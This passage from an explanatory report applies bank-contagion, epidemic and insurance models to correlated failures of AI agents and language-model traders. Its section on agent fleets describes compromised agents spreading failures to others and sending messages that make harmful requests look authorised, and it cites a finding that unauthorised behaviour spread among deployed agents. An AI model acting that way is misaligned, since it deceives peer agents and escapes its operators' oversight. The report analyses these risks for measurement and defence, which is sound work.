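Accidental faults, such as a faulty update or an outage, do not depend on what an attacker wants, and Nagaraj and Lee treat them as the case in which p is fixed. Providers' status pages show that outages happen often enough to be counted. Past failures are therefore some guide to accidental shocks, provided the model and its suppliers have not changed much, but a weak guide to deliberate ones.

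### The probability that nobody can estimate

Nagaraj and Lee write that estimating their parameters is the central problem they leave unsolved, and that a company may have seen one fleet-wide shock in its history or none. The floor depends directly on this missing number. With a shock of 100, a mean private harm of 1 and a 95% level, it varies as follows:

| Assumed probability of the shock | Floor |
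|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 |
| 0.5% | 11 |
| 1% | 21 |
| 3% | 61 |
| 5% or more | 101 |

Suppose a company has run its agents for two years without a shared shock. Counting each week as one period, it can say with 95% confidence only that the weekly probability of a shared shock is below 2.8%. The floor could be anywhere from 1 to about 58, even if the company knew the shock's exact size. The size is also uncertain, and doubling it roughly doubles the floor.

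The floor theorem is still useful without calibration. If a shared shock is possible, adding more agents on the same model will not dilute it, whatever its probability. But this conclusion gives a company no figure to compare with a limit.

A company can also use the formula in reverse, in line with the reverse stress tests that Nagaraj and Lee recommend, which start from an unacceptable outcome and work back to what would cause it. If the company could bear an expected shortfall of 11 per agent, it would need the probability of a shock of 100 to be below 0.5% per period. Its managers could then ask security testers how much it would cost to break the shared model, and judge whether 0.5% is believable. If nobody can defend that figure, the company can reduce the size of the shock by taking permissions away from the agents, which lowers the floor even if the probability is unknown.

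## Contagion between banks and a simulated attack on an AI vendor

Taking permissions away from agents limits the harm from a shock that reaches all of them at once. A failure can also start in one agent and spread to others, and then the harm depends on how the agents are connected. Economists model this kind of contagion between banks, mainly using the loans banks make to each other.

### Who gets paid when a bank defaults

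When a bank can't repay its debts, its creditors receive less money, and some of them may then default too. Banks often lend to each other in circles, so what bank A can pay may depend on what bank B pays it, and B's payment may depend on A's. Eisenberg and Noe (2001, *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*) proved that a consistent set of payments always exists, and that under mild conditions there is only one.

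Their model has three rules, which Caccioli, Barucca and Kobayashi (2017) set out in *Network models of financial systemic risk*. A bank never pays more than it has. It pays its creditors as much as it can before its shareholders keep anything. If it can't pay in full, it pays every creditor the same fraction of what it owes them. Bank i's total payment pᵢ is therefore

pᵢ = the smaller of Dᵢ and eᵢ + Σⱼ Πⱼᵢ · pⱼ

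Here Dᵢ is bank i's total debt to other banks, eᵢ is what it holds outside the banking system, and Πⱼᵢ is the share of bank j's debts owed to bank i.

Suppose there are three banks, with all amounts in millions of dollars.

| Bank | Outside assets | Loans to other banks | Debts to other banks | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 10 (to C) | 100 (60 to B, 40 to C) | 40 |
| B | 10 | 60 (to A) | 50 (to C) | 20 |
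| C | 20 | 90 (40 to A, 50 to B) | 10 (to A) | 100 |

Bank A then loses 80 on its outside assets, which leaves it with 50. The payments follow in three steps:

- If C repays its loan, A has 50 + 10 = 60 to cover debts of 100. It pays 60% of each debt, or 36 to B and 24 to C.
- B has 10 + 36 = 46 to cover a debt of 50, so it defaults as well and pays C 46.
- C has 20 + 24 + 46 = 90 and owes only 10. It repays A in full, as the first step assumed, so the payments are consistent.

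A's shareholders lose 40, B's lose 20 and C's lose 20, which adds up to the original loss of 80. *Rethinking Financial Contagion* (Visentin, Battiston and D'Errico, 2016) shows that shareholders' losses always add up to the original loss in Eisenberg and Noe's model, so the network determines who bears a loss but can't make it larger.

A failed bank often has to sell its assets quickly and cheaply. Rogers and Veraart added this cost to the model in 2013. If each failed bank in the example loses a fifth of everything it has left, C's loss doubles to about 40 and the total rises from 80 to about 100.

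Economists still use both versions. *Held-to-Maturity Accounting* (2026) uses Rogers and Veraart's version to trace how losses spread between banks. *Can Nash inform capital requirements?* (Ararat and Feinstein, 2025) uses the original to divide a system-wide capital requirement among the banks.

### DebtRank and losses before default

In Eisenberg and Noe's model, a bank that loses 99% of its equity does no harm to its lenders, because it can still repay them. DebtRank drops this assumption. It gives each bank a distress score h, which is the share of its equity that it has lost, and assumes that if a borrower loses 10% of its equity, its lenders immediately mark down their loans to it by 10%. Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015) derived the rule from banks' balance sheets in a paper titled *DebtRank*:

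new loss of lender i = Σⱼ (loan from i to j / equity of i) × new loss of borrower j

Both losses are shares of the bank's equity. Suppose A now loses only 4 on its outside assets:

- A's equity falls from 40 to 36, so its distress score is 10%.
- B marks down its loan of 60 to A by 10%. That costs B 6, or 30% of its equity. C marks down its loan of 40 to A by 10%, which costs C 4, or 4% of its equity.
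- C marks down its loan of 50 to B by 30%, which costs 15. A marks down its loan of 10 to C by 4%, which costs 0.4.
- A's extra loss passes to B and C again, and the rounds continue until the new losses are negligible.

A ends up losing 19% of its equity, B 57% and C 36%. Together they lose about 55, almost fourteen times the original loss. In Eisenberg and Noe's model, A would lose 4 and the other two would lose nothing.

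The original version let each bank pass on distress only the first time a loss reached it, which would give a total of 29 here. Battiston, Puliga and colleagues introduced this version in *DebtRank* (2012) and applied it to the Federal Reserve's $1.2 trillion of emergency lending in 2008–10. They found that the 22 institutions that received most of the money all became systemically important at the peak of the crisis.

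From one round to the next, losses are multiplied by roughly the largest eigenvalue of the table of loans divided by equity. In the example it is 0.77, so the losses shrink and the distress dies out. If it is above 1, even a tiny loss grows until at least one bank fails.

Bardoscia and colleagues applied their version to 183 European banks. Banks publish only their total lending to other banks, so the researchers generated plausible networks of individual loans. When they reduced the value of every bank's outside assets by 0.5%, contagion multiplied the resulting losses by about three in normal periods and six during the crisis. In both 2008 and 2013, the banks that could do the most damage to the others were also the most vulnerable.

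DebtRank's main weakness is its assumption that lenders mark down loans in exact proportion to the borrower's loss of equity. After its first loss, B still has 14 of equity and could repay everyone, so C's loss reflects fear of default, not a missed payment. Banks do mark down derivatives this way, but Visentin and colleagues note that ordinary loans between banks do not change value with the market. DebtRank is therefore better for warning about fragile networks than for estimating lenders' losses.

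*Understanding Financial Contagion* (Caccioli, 2025) describes how Poledna and Thurner used the score to design a tax. In their simulated economy, taxing each new interbank loan according to the systemic risk it added made large cascades less likely without reducing the credit available to firms. A tax based only on loan size reduced that credit.

### Why losses on loans explain little by themselves

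Economists have simulated chains of bank defaults in at least thirteen countries, including the United States, Germany, Italy and Mexico. Visentin and colleagues report that these studies generally found such chains very unlikely, though potentially very costly. Most banks have enough equity to absorb the failure of one borrower.

Part of that result follows from the models, because those based on Eisenberg and Noe's rules do not allow a network to amplify losses. Much of the damage in 2007–09 also came without defaults. The Basel Committee estimated that two thirds of losses came from marking down claims on weakened firms, and Britain's Financial Services Authority put the share at four fifths.

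Contagion becomes much more serious when it spreads through other channels as well. In a fire sale, a bank in trouble sells assets quickly, the price falls, and every other bank that holds those assets loses money. In a run, depositors and lenders withdraw their money, so trouble passes from lender to borrower. Caccioli describes tests on Austria's banks in which losses on loans and falling asset prices each caused little contagion alone, but together could destabilise the system if banks held similar enough assets. A study of Mexican banks found that ignoring the interaction between these channels greatly understated losses.

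When banks respond to a loss by selling assets to reduce their debt relative to equity, they push prices down further. Caccioli reports that this makes the system less stable than if banks did nothing until they failed.

### A simulated attack on an AI vendor

Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, combined bank contagion with the spread of a cyberattack between AI vendors. The simulation has 60 vendors, 220 banks, about 2,500 links between vendors and the banks that use them, and 1,400 loans between banks. It starts with an attack on one vendor and repeats these steps each day for about a month:

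- A compromised vendor infects each vendor that shares a bank customer with it with a probability of 10%. It recovers with a probability of 18%.
- A compromised vendor may disrupt the banks it serves. Each disruption adds between 0.10 and 0.35 to a bank's impairment, which runs from 0 to 1. Disruption is likelier if the bank depends heavily on the vendor and on AI generally.
- Once a bank's impairment reaches 0.40, it causes losses at banks exposed to it. The loss is 55% of the exposure times the impairment, or the full 55% if the bank has defaulted.
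- A bank defaults if these losses exceed 94% of its regulatory capital.

As in DebtRank, banks in this simulation pass on losses before they default. Leytes gave each vendor a criticality score, made banks more likely to use vendors with higher scores, and ran 150 simulations of attacks on vendors in three tiers.

| Vendor attacked | Most vendors compromised at once | Most banks impaired at once | Banks that defaulted | Average loss |
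|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 43 | 128 | 8.1 | $1,612 billion |
| Middle tier | 22 | 71 | 1.4 | $194 billion |
| Bottom tier | 6 | 12 | 0 | $0 |

A simulated attack on a top-tier vendor caused about 8.3 times as much loss as an attack on a middle-tier vendor, although top-tier vendors were only about 3.1 times as critical. Leytes concludes that supervisors can't rely on a score that treats harm as proportional to criticality.

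Most of the difference comes from the number of defaults, which is 5.8 times as high, while the loss per default is only 1.4 times as high. In the bottom tier, twelve banks were impaired but the loss was zero, which suggests that the simulation counts a loss only when a bank defaults. Any model with such a threshold will tend to produce losses that rise faster than the shock, so the direction of the result is plausible, but the figure of 8.3 depends on where Leytes set the threshold.

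The way the attack spreads between vendors matters even more. The average vendor shares a bank with 41 others, and a compromise lasts about 5.6 days, so Leytes's formula gives about 23 onward infections per vendor. The loss in the top tier therefore reflects 43 of the 60 vendors being compromised at once, not one vendor failing. Two companies that sell to the same bank may have no technical connection, and Leytes concedes that the spread of a real attack would depend on shared code and login systems, not just on shared customers.

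Leytes generated all the data at random from chosen distributions and says that no figure is a forecast for a real institution. The results therefore can't show how likely such an attack is, how much it would cost, or which real vendors matter most. Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells fraud-detection software to banks and so belongs to the industry in the simulation.

The simulations can show which assumptions drive the outcome. Doubling the time vendors take to fix a compromise raised the average loss for the top tier by 45%. Attacking two top vendors at once nearly doubled it, while attacking ten bottom-tier vendors at once caused almost no loss. When Leytes let customers of impaired banks withdraw deposits, with a 0.5% chance per customer per day, the threshold for the worst 5% of losses rose by about 18%. A supervisor could rerun the model with real data once banks have reported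 which vendors they use, as new European rules require, but those reports would not show the connections between vendors.

### When a failure spreads through a fleet of agents

Nagaraj and Lee use a simpler model for AI agents that can compromise one another. Each agent is linked to c others on average, and a compromise crosses each link with probability q. The product R = c · q is the average number of agents that one compromised agent would compromise directly. If every agent has ten links and a compromise crosses 15% of them, R is 1.5.

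Below R = 1 an outbreak dies out. With R = 0.8, one compromised agent leads on average to 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 compromised agents in total, whether the fleet has a thousand agents or a million. Above 1, an outbreak can reach a large share of the fleet, S. An agent escapes only if none of its compromised neighbours passes the failure on. The number that would do so follows a Poisson distribution with mean R · S, so the chance of escape is e^(−R·S) and

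S = 1 − e^(−R·S)

| Onward infections per agent (R) | Share of agents reached, one connected fleet | Share reached, four separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| 1.2 | 31% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 15% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |

These shares apply only if the outbreak takes off. The chance that an outbreak starting from a randomly chosen agent takes off is also S, so at R = 1.5 about 42% of outbreaks die out by chance. A company that has seen three small outbreaks die out has therefore learned little about its risk of a large one, because all three would die out 7% of the time at R = 1.5 and about a third of the time at R = 1.2.

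Nagaraj and Lee simulated random networks of 4,000 agents, and their results closely matched the formula. They did not estimate R for any real fleet. Real networks may also have a few members with far more links than the rest, unlike the random networks in the model. Caccioli reports that such hubs make banking networks more resilient to the failure of a random bank but more fragile if a hub fails. An agent that gives instructions to hundreds of others could be such a hub.

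### What separate groups achieve

Dividing agents into groups that cannot reach each other confines an outbreak to the group where it starts. With R = 2, an outbreak reaches 80% of a connected fleet. If the fleet is split into sixteen equal groups, the outbreak still reaches 80% of its own group, but that is only 5% of the fleet. An attack that succeeds on one model may fail on another, so using different models in different agents can lower q and may bring R below 1.

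Grouping protects only against an outbreak that starts in one place. An attacker who compromises an agent in each of the sixteen groups can reach as much of the fleet as if there were no groups. A single starting point is a more reasonable assumption for accidental failures. Grouping also does not protect against a shared fault in the underlying model, which affects every agent without spreading through the links between them.

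The groups also have to be separated along every route by which a compromise can spread. Nagaraj and Lee add a second route, in which a compromised agent sends another agent a message that makes a harmful request look authorised. The second agent then acts with its own legitimate permissions, so no security system has failed. If R is 0.8 through shared tools and 0.4 through messages, the total is 1.2, and an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet even though each route looks safe by itself. If R through messages alone is above 1, separating the agents' tools and networks won't contain the outbreak, however many groups there are.

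Adding the two figures assumes that an agent persuaded by a message can spread the failure by both routes. If it can only pass on the message, the larger figure determines whether the outbreak grows, and a fleet with 0.8 and 0.4 would be safe. Nagaraj and Lee think the assumption is usually right when agents share a workspace, because the harmful action is often to write something that other agents read. They recommend the sum because it gives an earlier warning.

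### What counts as an exposure between AI systems

A loan between banks has an amount, a borrower and a lender, and both banks record it. AI systems have no such loans between them, so an analyst has to decide what else could carry a failure from one system to another. There are at least three candidates, and each needs a different control.

- **Shared tools and data.** One agent can corrupt a database or a code library that others use. If the tool fails by itself, however, all its users fail together in a common shock.
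- **Shared credentials.** A compromised agent that holds a common password or access key can reach everything the key opens, including other agents' work. A company can list these links from its access records without waiting for a failure.
- **One system reading another's output.** The failure travels in the text, as a false result or a persuasive instruction. Separating networks does not stop it if the agents can still exchange messages. Agents need to know where a message came from, and a request from another agent should not carry the authority of the person that agent works for.

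METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that unauthorised behaviour had spread among OpenAI agents. Contagion between agents is therefore a practical concern, though a general finding like this isn't enough to calculate R. There is also indirect evidence that the way information is presented can change an agent's decision. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee that swapped the colours of a trading signal, so that red meant good news and green meant bad. The agents were still given the correct probabilities, but about a quarter of their decisions became clear errors.

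Eisenberg and Noe's model does not apply to these links. A bank that falls 40 short divides the shortfall among its creditors, but an agent that writes a false result can pass the whole error to every agent that reads it. The total harm can therefore grow at each step, which their model rules out. Caccioli explains that when banks spread the same amount of lending across more borrowers, contagion first becomes more likely, because more banks are connected, and then less likely, because each loan is smaller. But in Nagaraj and Lee's model, extra links only raise R. Extra sources would protect an agent only if it compared them before acting.

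DebtRank transfers better to AI systems, because it needs only a table of how strongly each member affects the others. An entry could be the chance that one system fails because another gave it a wrong result. A company could estimate this in a test environment by inserting known errors into one agent's output and counting how many other agents act on them. If each error leads on average to more than one further error of the same kind, failures can spread widely through the network. The company could then repeat the test, blocking one type of link at a time, to find which type spreads the errors.

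## Language-model traders in simulated markets

AI agents that watch the same price can affect one another without exchanging messages. Trading is also the use of AI where risk measures from banking apply without adaptation, because a trader's losses are in money and can be any size. Because records of real language-model traders are still short, researchers have mostly studied them in simulated markets, where the asset's true value is known and researchers can measure how far the price strays from it.

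### Errors that do not average out

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked whether better models make a market safer. They split each trader's order into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between the price and the true value, as when a trader buys a share worth $120 for $100. The non-corrective part covers everything else that affects the order, such as a recent trend. If these second parts have variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the variance of their average over N traders is

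(1 − ρ) · σ² / N + ρ · σ²

The first term disappears as the market grows, but the second remains, much like the floor for a fleet of agents that share one model.

To estimate ρ, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the price gap, the trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers per scenario, fitted a straight line predicting its order from the price gap, and correlated the residuals between models. A single model's residuals had a variance of 0.021, and averaging across more models could lower this only to 0.010. These figures imply an average correlation of about 0.48, so averaging any number of such models would reduce error no more than averaging about two independent ones.

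Among the 21 pairs of the seven models, the remainders were more correlated in pairs that scored higher on general ability tests, none of which involved trading. Having the same provider made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated errors.

The evidence about providers is thin because no provider had more than two models in the panel. Only three or four pairs of models shared a provider, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models on test questions and did find that a shared developer mattered.

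The result for capability is firmer, but it has other possible explanations. Weak models tend to answer more erratically, which lowers any correlation, and averaging five answers removes only part of that noise. The remainders also include sensible responses to an analyst's view as well as errors, because both count as non-corrective, so strong models may agree partly because they read the scenario correctly. As with the baselines that Jo and colleagues tested, the measured correlation depends on what the baseline leaves out.

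### A market with misleading commentary

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 after a third of the rounds and drops to 90 after two thirds. The language models see the price, their own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the true value. Other participants, called noise traders, buy and sell at random. After each round, the price moves in proportion to the average net order. Each run uses copies of a single model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a Gemini 2.0 Flash model).

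With no misleading information, the price stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced noise traders. When all the traders were language models, the average price error was 1.33 for Gemini, 1.69 for Haiku and 2.10 for Sonnet. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it placed the smallest orders for a given price gap.

In the next experiment, every trader also received eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the commentary was mixed and generic, all three models still did better than noise traders, and every order pushed the price in the right direction. When all eight comments claimed that the estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high, price errors rose with the share of language models and reached five to seven times those in a market of noise traders alone. Only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's then pushed the price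 in the right direction.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the set-up. The commentary was unanimous and constant, and it told traders to use the lower estimate, so a market that followed it would settle about a quarter below the true value. Each run also contained copies of only one model, so the experiment could not show whether similarity between different models adds to the damage. The paper's title combines the results from the 64 scenarios and the market, but no single experiment tests the whole claim.

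### Ten forecasters worth 1.4

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where traders bet on the answers to questions, so an answer's price works as a probability. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, traded on 50 two-option questions at a time. Each started with $100 and bet whenever its confidence in an answer exceeded that answer's price.

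The errors of two copies had a correlation of 0.70. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70) = 1.4

Adding more copies hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1 / 0.70, or about 1.4. Markets of 5 to 40 agents answered 66–70% of questions correctly, while one agent alone answered 70% correctly.

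The effective number describes how well averaging reduces errors, but it does not determine the all-fail rate, as worlds A and B showed. That rate depends on the whole distribution of the number of correct agents, which was concentrated at both ends, with all ten agents right or all ten wrong. Begin and colleagues compared this distribution with that of independent agents that are each wrong 44% of the time, which would all be right on 0.3% of questions and all wrong on 0.03%. In a model where question difficulty varies, like world B, the same error rate and a correlation of 0.70 would make all ten right on about 35% of questions and all wrong on about 24%.

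Using different models helped. Across four families of small models, the correlation between families was 0.40, at which ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. This is consistent with Ross and colleagues, who compared different models from the same provider, not copies of one model. A different model can be a better backup than another copy of the same model, even if it matters little which provider built it.

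Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a late stage of training that teaches a model to favour answers that raters prefer. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. The questions came from a test designed around common misconceptions, and this choice may inflate all these figures. Part of the 0.70 may also come from the market, since copies of the same Llama model that answered separately, without seeing a price, had a correlation of 0.59.

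### Multiplying adoption, similarity and feedback

Meng and Chen (2026) tried to put a number on the danger for a whole market. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, has the same main title as the European Systemic Risk Board's report but is a separate work. It defines an index:

r = (adoption × similarity × feedback) / price impact

Adoption is the share of institutions that trade on AI signals, and similarity is how much those signals have in common. Feedback is how strongly a wrong price changes the asset's real value, for example when a falling share price makes it harder for a company to borrow. Price impact is how far an order moves the price.

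Each error leads to another r times as large, so the total is 1 / (1 − r) times the first error, as with agents that copy one another. Meng and Chen multiply extreme losses by this figure. If adoption, similarity or feedback is zero, r is zero and losses are not amplified. Their estimates of these three inputs, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.28, multiply to 0.118. They put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which raises extreme losses by 18–54%. With those three estimates, an r of 0.15 corresponds to a price impact of 0.784, and an r of 0.35 to a price impact of 0.336. The table shows how the increase in extreme losses depends on adoption if the other inputs stay fixed.

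| Institutions using AI signals | Price impact 0.784 | Price impact 0.336 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5% |
| 40% | 9% | 25% |
| 70% | 18% | 54% |
| 100% | 27% | 100% |

### How much of the 18–54% comes from data

Meng and Chen used the quarterly reports in which large American investment managers list their holdings to measure how alike the managers' portfolios were, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical proportions). The average rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterwards, and reached 0.131 in the middle of 2020, during the pandemic. The increase is small and the comparison ends in 2022, so it provides almost no evidence about language models. Index funds and the growth of a few technology companies could also make portfolios more alike. Meng and Chen try to control for both, and describe their evidence about causes as suggestive.

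The three inputs are further removed from the data:

- **Similarity (0.60).** The returns of institutions that mention AI in their filings differed from one another 36% less than those of other institutions. In the model, that gap equals the square of the similarity, and the square root of 0.36 is 0.60. This assumes that AI is what made the returns alike and that the two groups are otherwise equally noisy.
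- **Adoption (0.70).** This comes from the trend towards similar portfolios, which is also the main evidence that adoption makes portfolios similar. In Meng and Chen's own simulation, adoption reached only about 40%, which would cut the increase in extreme losses to 10–25%.
- **Feedback (0.28).** This is how long gaps between share prices and analysts' forecasts tend to last. Such gaps can also last because investors learn slowly, with no AI involved. Halving the estimate would cut the increase to 8–21%.

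The model's treatment of price impact is also questionable. Each order moves the price less as adoption grows, which normally means the market is deeper and can absorb more selling. Meng and Chen describe this as a loss of depth, and because they divide by price impact, the smaller impact raises their index. The filings therefore support a modest rise in similarity, while the 18–54% comes mainly from the model.

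### Selling that creates its own correlation

The idea of feedback does not depend on those estimates. *Fire sales forensics* (Cont and Wagalath, 2012) explains how forced selling can make unrelated assets fall together. Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own money and $90 million of borrowed money, and may hold assets worth at most 12 times its own money. If its $100 million of assets lose 5%, it has $95 million of assets and $5 million of its own money, a ratio of 19. It must sell $35 million to return to the limit. A loss of less than 1.8% would not force any sales.

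When a fund is forced to sell some of everything it owns, it pushes down the prices of assets that have nothing else in common. If the news about two assets is independent, and the forced sales typically move both prices as much as the news does, the correlation between their price changes rises from 0 to 0.5. If the sales move prices twice as much as the news does, it rises to 0.8. Something similar happened in August 2007, when a large fund sold its positions. Other funds with the same strategy lost heavily, while index funds were unaffected.

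Language models can add to such selling without borrowing. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, recorded how three models traded a small holding after price changes of different sizes, then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents behaved the same way. A wave of outside selling lowered the price by 9.2% without agents. The fall was 13.8% with 200 agents that followed DeepSeek's behaviour and 23.7% with 800, because DeepSeek often sold after a steep fall once its holding had lost money. Agents that followed an OpenAI model did not react to price changes alone, and the fall stayed at 9.2%.

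### Copulas and CoVaR fitted to calm periods

A copula fitted to calm months captures the dependence that comes from news but little of the dependence that comes from selling, because losses in those months were too small to trigger that selling. A Student t copula allows for joint extremes, but its parameters still describe the market in which they were estimated. If more traders later adopt similar models, the parameters change.

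The risk of a crash can rise abruptly as the number of agents grows. Wang and Saxena also gave their agents a false report that the company was under investigation. When 100 agents followed DeepSeek's behaviour, only 2% of runs ended in a price fall of at least 5%. That share rose to 30% for 150 agents and 92% for 200. An analyst who had watched only the market with 100 agents would have seen almost no crashes and could not have predicted the rate with 200.

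CoVaR has the same problem, and it also generally relies on a few extreme market days. If losses are jointly normal, a bank whose losses have a correlation of 0.2 with the system's has a ΔCoVaR of 0.7 percentage points at the 95% level when weekly system volatility is 2%. If joint selling raises the correlation to 0.6 and the volatility to 4%, ΔCoVaR rises to 3.9 points, about six times as high. Adrian and Brunnermeier let their estimates vary with market conditions, but estimates based on past conditions can't capture the effect of traders who were not yet in the market.

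In Meng and Chen's model, widespread use of similar AI lowers everyday volatility but raises it in the tail, so risk estimates based on calm periods could fall even as tail risk grows.

An analyst may do better to measure how each model responds to a falling price, as Wang and Saxena did, and then work out the joint effect of many such traders. The analyst can do this without waiting for a crash, but needs a believable model of the market.

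### From simulated markets to real ones

The simulated markets leave out much of what might stop a crash. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that theirs has one asset and simplified trading, and that real traders would adapt. The results also depend on who else is trading. In Wang and Saxena's market, some traders buy whenever the price falls below the true value. Doubling the number of these traders prevented 200 agents from causing a crash after the false report, but 400 agents still caused one.

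Crashes also depended on when the agents traded. The agents normally made a decision every four minutes, so all their orders arrived within one short window. When each agent traded at its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs, down from 100%, although 600 agents still did so in 97%. Mixing three models from different companies reduced crashes less. With 200 agents, the mixed group caused a crash in 92% of runs, because all three models usually sold on the false report.

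A check by Wang and Saxena supports the method. They replaced the recorded behaviour with live calls to the OpenAI model, which received prices that its own agents had already moved. With 200 agents, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs, the same as with the recorded behaviour.

Nobody has yet shown that language models caused a crash in a real market. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, describes simultaneous selling by similar agents only as "mechanistically plausible". In lecture slides titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) argues that AI systems reacting to each other's trades could together absorb a shock or amplify it, and that shared models make amplification more likely.

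Wang and Saxena report that the broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts traded by AI agents by September 2026. In a simulated market five times deeper than their usual one, 1,500 agents were enough to cause a crash after the false report. That is about 1% of the Robinhood accounts, but the comparison assumes that this 1% would all trade one stock on one model's decisions. Robinhood could check how realistic that assumption is by counting how many of the accounts hold the same stock and how many sell within minutes of a sharp fall.

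## How insurers estimate losses that hit many customers at once

Insurers already sell cover for AI failures, so they have to price the risk of joint failure with almost no record of past losses. Most insurance works because customers have accidents separately. The number of houses that burn down each year is fairly steady, and the other owners' premiums pay for them. This arrangement fails when a hurricane damages thousands of houses at once, and a fault in a widely used AI model could likewise harm many of the companies that depend on it at the same time.

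### Accumulation risk and probable maximum loss

Accumulation risk is an insurer's risk that one event will trigger claims from many customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the main sources of this risk for AI. One is dependence on a few suppliers, since three providers account for over 80% of business use of large AI models and three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing behind AI agents. An attack that works on every model, or agents that set off failures in one another, could also cause many claims. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance and so has a commercial interest in the market the report describes.

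Losses can also hit many customers at once without any system failing. For example, a court ruling that widens the liability of companies using AI could raise claims on every policy. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

Insurers usually measure accumulation by the probable maximum loss, the yearly loss they expect to exceed only once in a given number of years, often 100 or 250. A 1-in-100-year loss is the 99% value-at-risk of a year's claims. Insurers use the probable maximum loss to decide how much capital to hold and how much cover (reinsurance) to buy from other insurers.

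### A thousand policies and one shared model

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each paying $1 million if the customer's AI system fails during the year. If each system has a 2% chance of failing, the insurer expects 20 claims a year.

Now suppose all the customers use the same model, which fails seriously one year in 200. In such a year, 40% of customers make a claim. Each customer's overall chance of a claim stays at 2% only if the chance in an ordinary year is (0.02 − 0.005 × 0.4) / 0.995, or 1.81%.

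An insurer that did not know about the shared failure might instead use a one-factor Gaussian copula. In this example, two policies have a failure correlation of 0.037, which the copula reproduces with a score correlation of about 0.2.

| Claims in a year (also the loss in $ millions) | Independent failures | Shared model failure | Gaussian copula, same correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 20 | 20 | 20 |
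| 1-in-100-year loss | 31 | 30 | about 130 |
| 1-in-250-year loss | 33 | 387 | about 170 |
| Average of the worst 1% of years | 33 | 216 | about 173 |

The 1-in-100-year loss does not reflect the shared failure, which happens less than once in 100 years on average. The 1-in-250-year loss is almost twelve times as high as it would be if failures were independent. The copula overstates the first figure and understates the second because it spreads the effect of the correlation over many moderately bad years instead of concentrating it in one disastrous year.

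The result also depends heavily on how often the shared failure happens and what share of customers claim, and nobody knows either number. If the shared failure happened once in 300 years, the 1-in-250-year loss would fall from 387 to 34. If it happened once in 200 years but only 10% of customers claimed, the loss would be about 92.

Shared failures raise the price of insurance because the insurer has to hold more capital. Suppose it holds enough to pay the 1-in-250-year loss beyond the expected claims, and the capital costs 10% a year. That adds $1,300 to the $20,000 of expected claims per policy when failures are independent, and $36,700 with the shared failure, although no customer is more likely to claim.

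The example also shows why exclusions appeal to insurers. Excluding the shared failure would remove only 2 of the insurer's 20 expected claims, but it would cut the 1-in-250-year loss from 387 to about 30. Customers would bear the losses from the shared failure themselves.

### Exclusions, limits and silent cover

Trout and colleagues report that insurers use two blunt methods to limit losses that hit many customers at once. They exclude large outages at model providers, and they keep policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. A limit on each policy caps the loss from one customer, but a thousand policies with limits of $10 million each could still cost $10 billion.

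Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found a public position for 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Insurers offered cover in 53% of these, excluded the threat in 20%, and left the matter unclear in the other 27%, usually because an older policy did not mention AI. The counts come largely from public descriptions and marketing, so they don't show which claims insurers would pay.

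Several products cover false statements by a model, copyright claims or a gradual loss of accuracy, but none covers the losses that spread across many insurers' customers when a widely used model fails. Leung and colleagues consider this the only truly new insurance problem in their survey. They argue that buyers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the full correlated loss, and that the possible loss has no upper bound. The second argument is stronger for the economy than for a single insurer, because policy limits cap what an insurer can owe.

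They also assume that every customer of a failed model faces a claim at the same time. Trout and colleagues point out that providers run several models with different weaknesses, and that most application developers keep a backup with another provider, though the backup helps mainly in an outage.

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued forms for general liability policies that exclude losses arising from generative AI. Insurers could adopt them from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion that applies to other lines, such as the liability of company directors. Lawyers Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan describe a narrower exclusion in professional liability, where an underwriter may cover a professional who fails to catch a model's mistake, but not a fault in the firm's own software, which could occur on a large scale.

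Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that don't mention AI, known as "silent" cover. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, says in *Mind the Gap* that it is still unclear how existing policies respond when AI goes wrong. The company has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Its public materials suggest that it controls accumulation through limits on each guarantee and regular reports from customers. The head of its AI insurance team says in *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance* that the company is using its research to develop its own accumulation controls.

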